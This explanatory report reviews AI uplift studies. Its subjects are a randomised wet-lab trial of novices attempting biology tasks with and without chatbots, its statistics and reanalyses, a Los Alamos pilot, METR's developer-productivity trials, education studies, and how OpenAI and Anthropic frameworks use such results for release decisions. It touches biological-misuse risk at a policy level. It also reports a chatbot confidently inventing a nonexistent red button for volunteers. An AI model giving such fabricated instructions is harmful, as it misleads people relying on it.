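The table shows the results for each task. The rounded success rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

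| Task | AI group | Control group | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

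The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, meaning no difference. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). One more success in the AI group would have lowered the P value to about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. One person's success would not change how useful AI is, so it makes more sense to treat the result as moderate evidence of a benefit than as a failure to find one.

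Other results for growing cells also favored the AI group. Its members succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the group without AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That last comparison is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because it leaves out people who may have quit because of how the work was going, and because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. They also used one-sided tests, as OpenAI had.

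### How the trial lost its power

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of participants. When the outcome is success or failure, power also depends on how many participants succeed, because very few successes leave little to compare.

From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At those rates, about 14 of the 76 people without AI and 31 of the 77 with it would have succeeded, but only five and four did.

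The researchers expected 53% of the control group to succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at assembling DNA and 42% to produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did. Since the main outcome required success at all three tasks, almost nobody achieved it. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise to about 12.3%. If AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who completed the core tasks, the trial would still have had an almost two in three chance of finding no significant difference. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%. Reaching 80% power for the smaller effect would have required about 315 people in each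 group, four times as many as took part.

### What the result rules out

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The confidence interval shows how large. In this trial, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

The researchers planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a difference of 21.6 percentage points, which implies a risk ratio of 2.15. The trial rules out the expected uplift when it is measured as a difference, because the 95% interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. It does not rule it out when measured as a ratio, because 2.15 lies inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Far fewer novices succeeded with AI than the researchers expected, but the trial does not rule out that AI could double a novice's chances.

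To conclude that AI makes no important difference, researchers first have to decide the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the interval excludes anything larger. The trial's interval excludes the ratio of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect, but it doesn't exclude a ratio of 2.

Hong and colleagues tried to get a more precise answer by combining all five tasks in one statistical model. The model estimates each participant's ability, each task's difficulty, and how much AI helped on each task. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so a result on one task influences the estimates for the others. Because the AI group did better on most individual tasks, the model produced a positive estimate for the main outcome, completing the core tasks (a risk ratio of 1.32), even though one fewer person in the AI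 group completed them.

For a new task of the same general kind, the model predicts a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval gives the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, provided that the model is right. The model puts the probability that AI would help at all on such a task at about 86%. (The upper limit of 2.62 happens to match the one for the main outcome, but the two come from separate calculations.)

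The proviso matters because Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results. They compared several versions of the model by how well each predicted data it had not used. The version that links the tasks did only slightly better than one that estimates them separately. The combined estimates were similar in all versions, which is reassuring, but the estimates for individual tasks differed. Five tasks also give little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks, and that variation largely determines how high to set the upper limit for an untested task.

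Hong and colleagues write that their estimate excludes average effects above 2.6 for a single task. This is a reasonable summary for novices using the models of mid-2025, but the effect on a longer project could be larger. If AI doubled the chance of success at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by eight.

### Intermediate steps and final success

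Recording how far people got is another way to learn more from a trial with few successes. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's own account reports 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22, probably because it counts only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps in total.

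The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is decent evidence that AI helped, but it is much weaker than the count suggests because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so if more people in one group start a task, that group can stay ahead for most of the steps without any further help. If each step were an independent coin toss, chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 100,000 trials. An analysis that allows for the dependence between steps gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

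The choice of steps also matters, because some of the 22 require very little, such as reporting that one has started or requesting materials, whether or not they are the right ones. Hong and colleagues preregistered one harder milestone for each task. The AI group did better on three of the four, though not significantly on any of them. On the fourth, producing a virus, the groups were practically equal, at 13.0% with AI and 13.2% without.

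Partial progress is still relevant to misuse. An attacker isn't limited to eight weeks, and someone who has got most of the way may finish with more time or find a partner with the missing skill. But early progress may lead nowhere if the person has already made a mistake that will ruin the result. The trial had many such cases.

### Why AI didn't help more

People in the AI group sent their chatbots an average of 23 prompts a day, but neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. When asked what had helped them most, both groups named YouTube more often than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading about it.

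Non-verbal reasoning did predict success. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of it had 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully, while having AI was associated with odds about 1.8 times as high. On this task, where AI seemed to help most, a moderate difference in reasoning ability therefore mattered about as much as access to every leading model.

Some readers took the null result as confirmation that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain only through practice. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the trial with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI helped novices a great deal. It concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It also points out that nobody has tested a novice who designs an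 experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, an arrangement that would largely remove the physical barriers.

The two studies do differ, but the results within the Active Site trial don't fit this explanation very well. The AI group had its clearest lead in growing cells, which is a delicate manual task. It did worse than the control group only in assembling DNA, which depends much more on decisions people can make at a computer. Hong and colleagues found that chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but was no more likely to get them right.

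*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined this step more closely using participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group requested the correct materials for assembling DNA, but only 12 completed the task. That would leave 44 people who apparently knew what to use but failed at the lab work, which looks like a lack of manual skill.

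According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Others used the right materials with an unsuitable method. In their final attempt, only 29 people chose materials and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 21% of the 56 but 41% of those 29, so manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

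The 41% success rate among people who chose correctly may overstate everyone's chances with perfect advice, because those people may have been more careful or more able, and so more likely to succeed at the bench as well. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. This would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group.

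The reanalysis also shows that counting completed steps can overstate progress. The original trial credited 27 people with choosing the correct materials, but they then used a combination or method that couldn't work.

### What experts had predicted

The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), none of whom yet knew the results. The table compares their median forecasts with what happened. The last column divides one median by the other.

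| | Control group | AI group | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts for the AI group were clearly too high. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 2% to 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. The evidence against the control-group forecast is much weaker, because the control group's interval of about 3% to 14% includes the median forecast of 12%.

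Parry and colleagues report that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least. This is true of their predictions of success rates, although the samples were small and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The virologists were more accurate than the superforecasters about how much AI would help. They greatly overestimated what novices could do, but they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, very close to the factor of 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated from all five tasks. The superforecasters expected the rate to double.

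A forecast of uplift combines a guess about how well people do without AI with a guess about how much AI adds. Before the trial, biologists disagreed widely about how well people would do without it. METR considers the new baseline for novices without AI one of the trial's main contributions, because it will help people judge how serious a future increase is. The baseline also shows that some of the danger exists without AI, since five of the nine people who completed the core tasks had only the internet.

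### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for description

A much smaller hands-on study led its researchers to question whether uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and others at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, describes a pilot with ten staff members who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five had only the internet. They had two attempts at getting bacteria to produce a particular protein, a task that took three days.

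| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better in the first row, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a lead of two or more people about a quarter of the time. To be statistically significant, the lead had to be at least four. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which may have let some in the control group finish who would otherwise have failed.

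In early sessions, the team watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. o1 didn't invent buttons, but some people said its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim to describe how AI changes the way people work. They argue that a formal test of whether uplift occurred doesn't make sense, because participants vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They add that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A detailed record of mistakes can help people decide what to do about a risk, which a success rate can't. For example, if novices struggle with unfamiliar equipment,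 a developer could have its model refuse to explain how to operate that equipment.

The reanalysis of the Active Site trial supports part of this argument. Transcripts and notebooks showed that many people failed because they had chosen the wrong materials, which the success rates alone could not have revealed. This finding changes what one would expect from better models.

Variation between participants is a reason to recruit more of them, because chance is less likely to make large groups unequal. Observers who watch volunteers search for a red button can tell that the model misled them, but observation alone can't show whether the volunteers still did better than they would have with a search engine. Some decisions also require a yes or no, such as whether to release a model.

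Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that a larger study is better, other things being equal. They suggest that the number of people in the AI group should be roughly the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up on AI after a recent failure. If that chance is 1%, the AI group needs about 100 people. The rule is odd because an attacker's persistence doesn't determine how often AI turns failure into success. Even if AI enabled exactly 1% of people to succeed, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

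Their more useful advice is to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a study can't find uplift if the control group already succeeds. The Active Site trial met that condition, with 6.6% of the control group completing the core tasks, but its researchers still learned little about the main outcome because almost nobody succeeded with AI either. The task also has to be feasible with AI, and researchers can't know in advance whether it is feasible with the model they are testing.

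Their proposal to divide the work into separate segments would reduce this problem. If participants can attempt each segment even after failing the one before, researchers can compare the full groups on every segment. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed with their cells before they could try to produce a virus, so many never got to try.

### Repeating the trial with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable hands-on trial with 2026 models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later that year.

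There are reasons to expect a different result with newer models. Joe Torres, a researcher on the Active Site trial, told the newspaper that the chatbots used in it often gave plausible but wrong answers, and that newer models seem less prone to this. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. But this evidence concerns the quality of the advice, and people would still have to ask for it, follow it and carry out the work by hand.

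The forecasters expected little change. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A new trial of the same size could easily miss such gains. If the control group stayed at 6.6% and the AI group reached 11%, the difference would be significant only about a quarter of the time. A gain of 15 percentage points over the control group, METR's example of a result with clearer implications for policy, would be significant about 85% of the time. A second null result would therefore be good evidence against a gain that large, but it would leave open whether AI had started to help a few more novices succeed.

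## Studies of software development, office work and learning

Every participant in the Active Site trial stayed in one group for all eight weeks, and a repeat would need about 150 new people. Researchers who study ordinary work and learning have more choice in what they randomize. Programmers finish several tasks a week, pupils sit in classes, and companies often introduce a tool one department at a time, so researchers can randomize which tasks or classes get AI, or when each department starts using it.

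Misuse studies seldom use these designs, although the ten non-scientists in Zhang and colleagues' study did alternate between working with and without AI. A novice who has learned half a laboratory procedure from a chatbot keeps that knowledge when attempting the other half alone. A developer also can't release a possibly dangerous model to one city at a time to measure its effects.

### Randomising tasks, classes and start dates

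Suppose ten mechanics each repair 20 bicycles, and a coin toss before each repair decides whether the mechanic may use a chatbot. Like a crossover design, this compares each mechanic's repairs with and without the chatbot, so differences in speed between mechanics have little effect on the estimate. If the mechanics' average times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and each mechanic's own times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the time saved is about ±4 minutes. If five of the mechanics instead had a chatbot for all their repairs and the other five had none, the same 200 repairs would give an interval of about ±25 minutes.

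The extra precision comes with risks. A mechanic can use what he learns from the chatbot on repairs he does without it, which makes the uplift look too small. If he chooses the order of his repairs, he may put off the ones he has to do without the chatbot, or never do them. The organiser has still tested only ten mechanics, who may not resemble other mechanics.

Randomising whole classes or teams, as the Maryland trial did with instructors, limits spillover and also captures changes that affect everyone in a class, such as a teacher explaining less because pupils have a chatbot. Statisticians express the resulting loss of precision as

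design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 50 classes of 20 pupils and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 1,000 pupils then provide only as much information as about 345 pupils assigned individually.

In a staged roll-out, everyone gets the AI, but on different dates. Paskov and colleagues list such roll-outs among the solutions their interviewees proposed. Employers may accept this design more readily than an ordinary trial, because no employee has to go without the tool permanently. The table shows weekly repairs at two invented bicycle shops.

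| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A (chatbot from February) | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Shop B (chatbot from March) | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The usual analysis, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among those who have just received the AI. Suppose shop A gets a chatbot in February and gains four repairs, while shop B gains none. The estimated effect is four. In March, shop B gets its chatbot and also gains four repairs. But shop A gains another four that month because its mechanics are still getting better at using theirs, so the comparison gives an effect of zero. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing shop B only with shops that don't have a chatbot yet.

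If managers choose the order instead of leaving it to chance, the method also assumes that all the shops would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Economists call this parallel trends. The assumption fails if shop A's manager asked for the chatbot early because they expected a busy spring.

### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant's tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The participants were 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

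Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because developers listed their tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by splitting one job into three. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

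Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI condition happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. The figure measures the effect of having access to AI, whether or not developers used it. Screen recordings showed that they used no AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, so the slowdown on tasks where they did use it was probably a little larger.

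Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and had unwritten conventions that the AI had no information about. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help. These explanations are tentative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many subgroups.

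These results don't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025. A beginner, or an expert starting a new project, might have saved a lot of time with the same tools. Becker and colleagues also thought later models might well speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### What people believed about their own speed

The trial also collected estimates of AI's effect from the developers and from outside experts, who made theirs without knowing the result.

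| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before their tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Taking part in the study changed the developers' estimate of AI's effect by only four percentage points, although their forecast was wrong by 43. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly closely related to the actual times (a correlation of about 0.6), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel quicker.

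Workers who estimate how much time AI saves them can be wrong about whether it saves any. Surveys are still useful for finding out whether people like a tool, and if they do, that may be a good enough reason to provide it.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable because of how developers and tasks entered the study.

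Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that could take two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI.

When developers withhold tasks from a trial, much of the uplift can go unmeasured. For example, a developer might have 100 tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. If AI makes no difference to 70 of them and reduces each of the other 30 tasks to 40 minutes, it saves 18% of the total time. If the developer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks, the measured saving will be only 7.5%.

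METR's conclusion that its estimates are probably lower bounds is reasonable, though the data can't show how far the estimates fall below the true figure. The conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since developers badly misjudged the average effect, but they could still be right about which tasks suit AI. A developer who expects a task to take 20 hours without AI and two with it is also unlikely to be wrong about whether AI helps at all.

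Other problems arose after the coin toss. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers abandon mainly the hardest of these tasks, work without AI will look faster than it is, and AI will look less useful. Time also became harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. A developer who starts an agent, spends 40 minutes on another job and then checks the result for 10 minutes could reasonably report either 10 minutes or 50.

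The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not a reliable measure of progress in AI, because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, for a third of the pay, and they chose their tasks differently. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR repeated the experiment, but some developers refused to take part, which made the result hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* wrongly claimed that these refusals prevented METR from repeating it.

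METR is redesigning the study, partly because AI's effect on programmers helps determine how much it could speed up AI research, which some AI companies' safety policies cover. A shorter, better-paid experiment might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users and give less precise results. Setting the tasks would prevent developers from choosing them, but they would no longer be doing their own real work, which was the main strength of the original trial.

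### More code and finished software

In the first METR trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Counting lines would have shown a large gain, even though the tasks took longer. Many workplace studies count this kind of activity because software records it automatically.

A common measure is the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

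That is a before-and-after comparison, so its estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. Developers had started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could also use difference-in-differences. Their data covered 802 developers, though the main analysis used the 564 with at least three active months.

| Comparison | Pull requests relative to no AI |
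|---|---|
| Whole company, before and after | 2.09 |
| Each developer's own change, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, allowing for company-wide changes each month | 1.46 |
| Average since starting AI, compared only with colleagues who had not yet started | 1.14 to 1.18 |

The first figure is relative to early 2025, when some developers already used AI. He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The figures in the last row, which come from two statistical methods, are not significant at the 5% level. They are lower partly because they average over all the months since developers started using AI, including the early months, when developers gained less. The method behind the 1.46 gives 1.22 when its results are averaged in the same way. Developers also chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, so even the stricter estimates may partly reflect a busy month or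 a new project. The evidence supports the claim that AI increased pull requests, but not that it doubled them.

A public target also gives people a reason to divide their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company also changed how it checked code, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but code that works now could still be hard to maintain in two years.

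Starting to use AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI was poorly suited to large, mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards users, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Fewer developers had AI a year earlier, which reduces contamination, but anything else that changed during the year could affect the result. To check for this, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

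Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by an estimated 180%. They also raised the number of projects that developers worked on by an estimated 50% and the number of releases (packaged versions meant for users) by an estimated 30%.

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because only the first figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software themselves. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%.

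Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by weak links. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, test it and decide when to release it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

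Y = [½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on it afterwards, and each equals 1 before AI. (The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25.) If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

Counting releases can also understate the benefit, because a release may contain more improvements than it used to. However, Demirer and colleagues found that in four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose while use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

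### Evidence from office work and teaching

Studies of writing, consulting and customer support mostly find gains too. Demirer and colleagues say studies of AI and productivity, including those on coding, usually find gains of 15% to 50%, mainly with autocomplete and early chatbots. They also note that less experienced workers gained the most in writing and customer support, but that people do worse with AI on tasks the model can't handle. Most of these estimates cover particular tasks, so they may overstate the gain in an office's final output.

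How much AI appears to help teachers can depend on which outcome researchers measure. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review dated November 2026, covers 52 randomised trials and other studies designed to identify cause and effect. Twelve of them deal with educators' own work. In one that Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe in the review, university teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback without spending more time on it. Their students then wrote modestly better revisions, but didn't do significantly better on a later test.

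In a trial in England, teachers spent less time preparing lessons with AI, with no detected loss of quality in their plans. In a trial in Turkey that measured the effect on pupils, teachers mostly accepted AI-generated materials with little revision. Their pupils became less motivated, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores didn't change significantly overall, but they fell among pupils of teachers whose past performance was below the median.

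### Performance with AI and skill without it

Most productivity studies test people while they have the AI, but in education, what they can do afterwards matters more. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both among nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The final version of their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

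The school had already placed most pupils in classes at random. The researchers assigned each class to use textbooks and notes only, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a tutor version of the chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints instead of answers. In each of four sessions, pupils heard a review of a topic, practised with the help assigned to their class, and then took an exam on similar problems without any help. The table gives average scores, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

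| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| Tutor version | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no significant change) |

The plain chatbot improved pupils' work but reduced how much they learned from doing it. The size of the loss on the exam is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%. For the tutor version, the interval runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so it avoided most of the harm but may not have avoided all of it. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but didn't detectably improve learning.

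Pupils commonly asked the plain chatbot for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues examined whether its mistakes had misled pupils and concluded that the larger problem was pupils relying on it instead of working out answers themselves. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought it had improved their exam results.

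Which score matters depends on whether people will still have the AI when they need to perform. An office worker who always has an assistant may care mostly about her performance with it, but she still needs enough skill to notice its mistakes. The distinction also matters for misuse, because novices who learn a dangerous procedure from a model will still know it if the model is later blocked, while those who only copy its answers will need the model again for the next step. A misuse study could check whether participants had learned the procedure by testing them again without AI.

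Despite the Turkish result, chatbots can help people learn. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, American undergraduates who had studied a new topic with AI still knew more about it a week later. Those who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better ones while they had it, but not when they later wrote alone. Walker and colleagues suggest that AI is more likely to help people learn when they ask it to explain things than when they ask it to do the work. This is plausible, but the students in that experiment chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

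It is also unclear whether a chatbot should withhold answers. In another American experiment, students who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Unlike the plain chatbot, the better version in Turkey withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions. Bastani and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so the solutions may have mattered more than the hints.

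One study in the review used the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment, in which an outside event replaces random assignment. After the release, students on an American mathematics website began to spend less time on written practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which they couldn't. They also did worse on written problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. Comparing the two kinds of problem controls for changes that affect both equally, such as a general decline in effort. FutureEd notes that the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

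Only 10 of the 52 studies took place in American schools below university level, according to Education Week, and few followed students for long. In the Turkish trial, the exam came in the same 90-minute session as the practice. A loss measured so soon could fade once pupils revise, or grow if they copy answers all year. Skills might also decline at work. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it.

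## How results enter decisions about releasing a model

A company that tries out a coding assistant can act on the result almost directly, by paying for the tool if its programmers get more done. The developer of a new model has a harder decision, because an uplift study measures how much better volunteers do at a proxy task, while the developer has to decide whether releasing the model would make a disaster too likely. To make that decision, developers usually describe a threat scenario, set a capability threshold, test the model, judge whether it has reached the threshold, and add safeguards if it has.

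### From a threat scenario to safeguards

In one scenario in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, terrorists use a known biological or chemical agent to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the matching threshold, called High, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating such a threat.

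OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include a laboratory study by an outside organisation. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group assesses whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

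OpenAI can therefore release a model without any uplift study. If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model isn't High without further testing. A model that scores poorly on its own but helps people a great deal might then never get a trial, though such models are probably rare. When OpenAI published its GPT-4 study in 2024, it presented the experiment as a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further tests. Automated tests now come first, and a study with human participants is the follow-up.

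Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. In explaining its 2026 policy rewrite, the company describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

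Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An uplift trial can support such an argument, but no particular result is decisive. Leaving the tests open lets Anthropic adopt better ones as they appear, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what result would have changed a decision.

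### What the thresholds specify

To test whether a model has reached a threshold, researchers need to know whose performance to measure, what to compare it with, and how large a difference matters. Most thresholds leave out at least one of these.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. OpenAI's higher level, Critical, applies if a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

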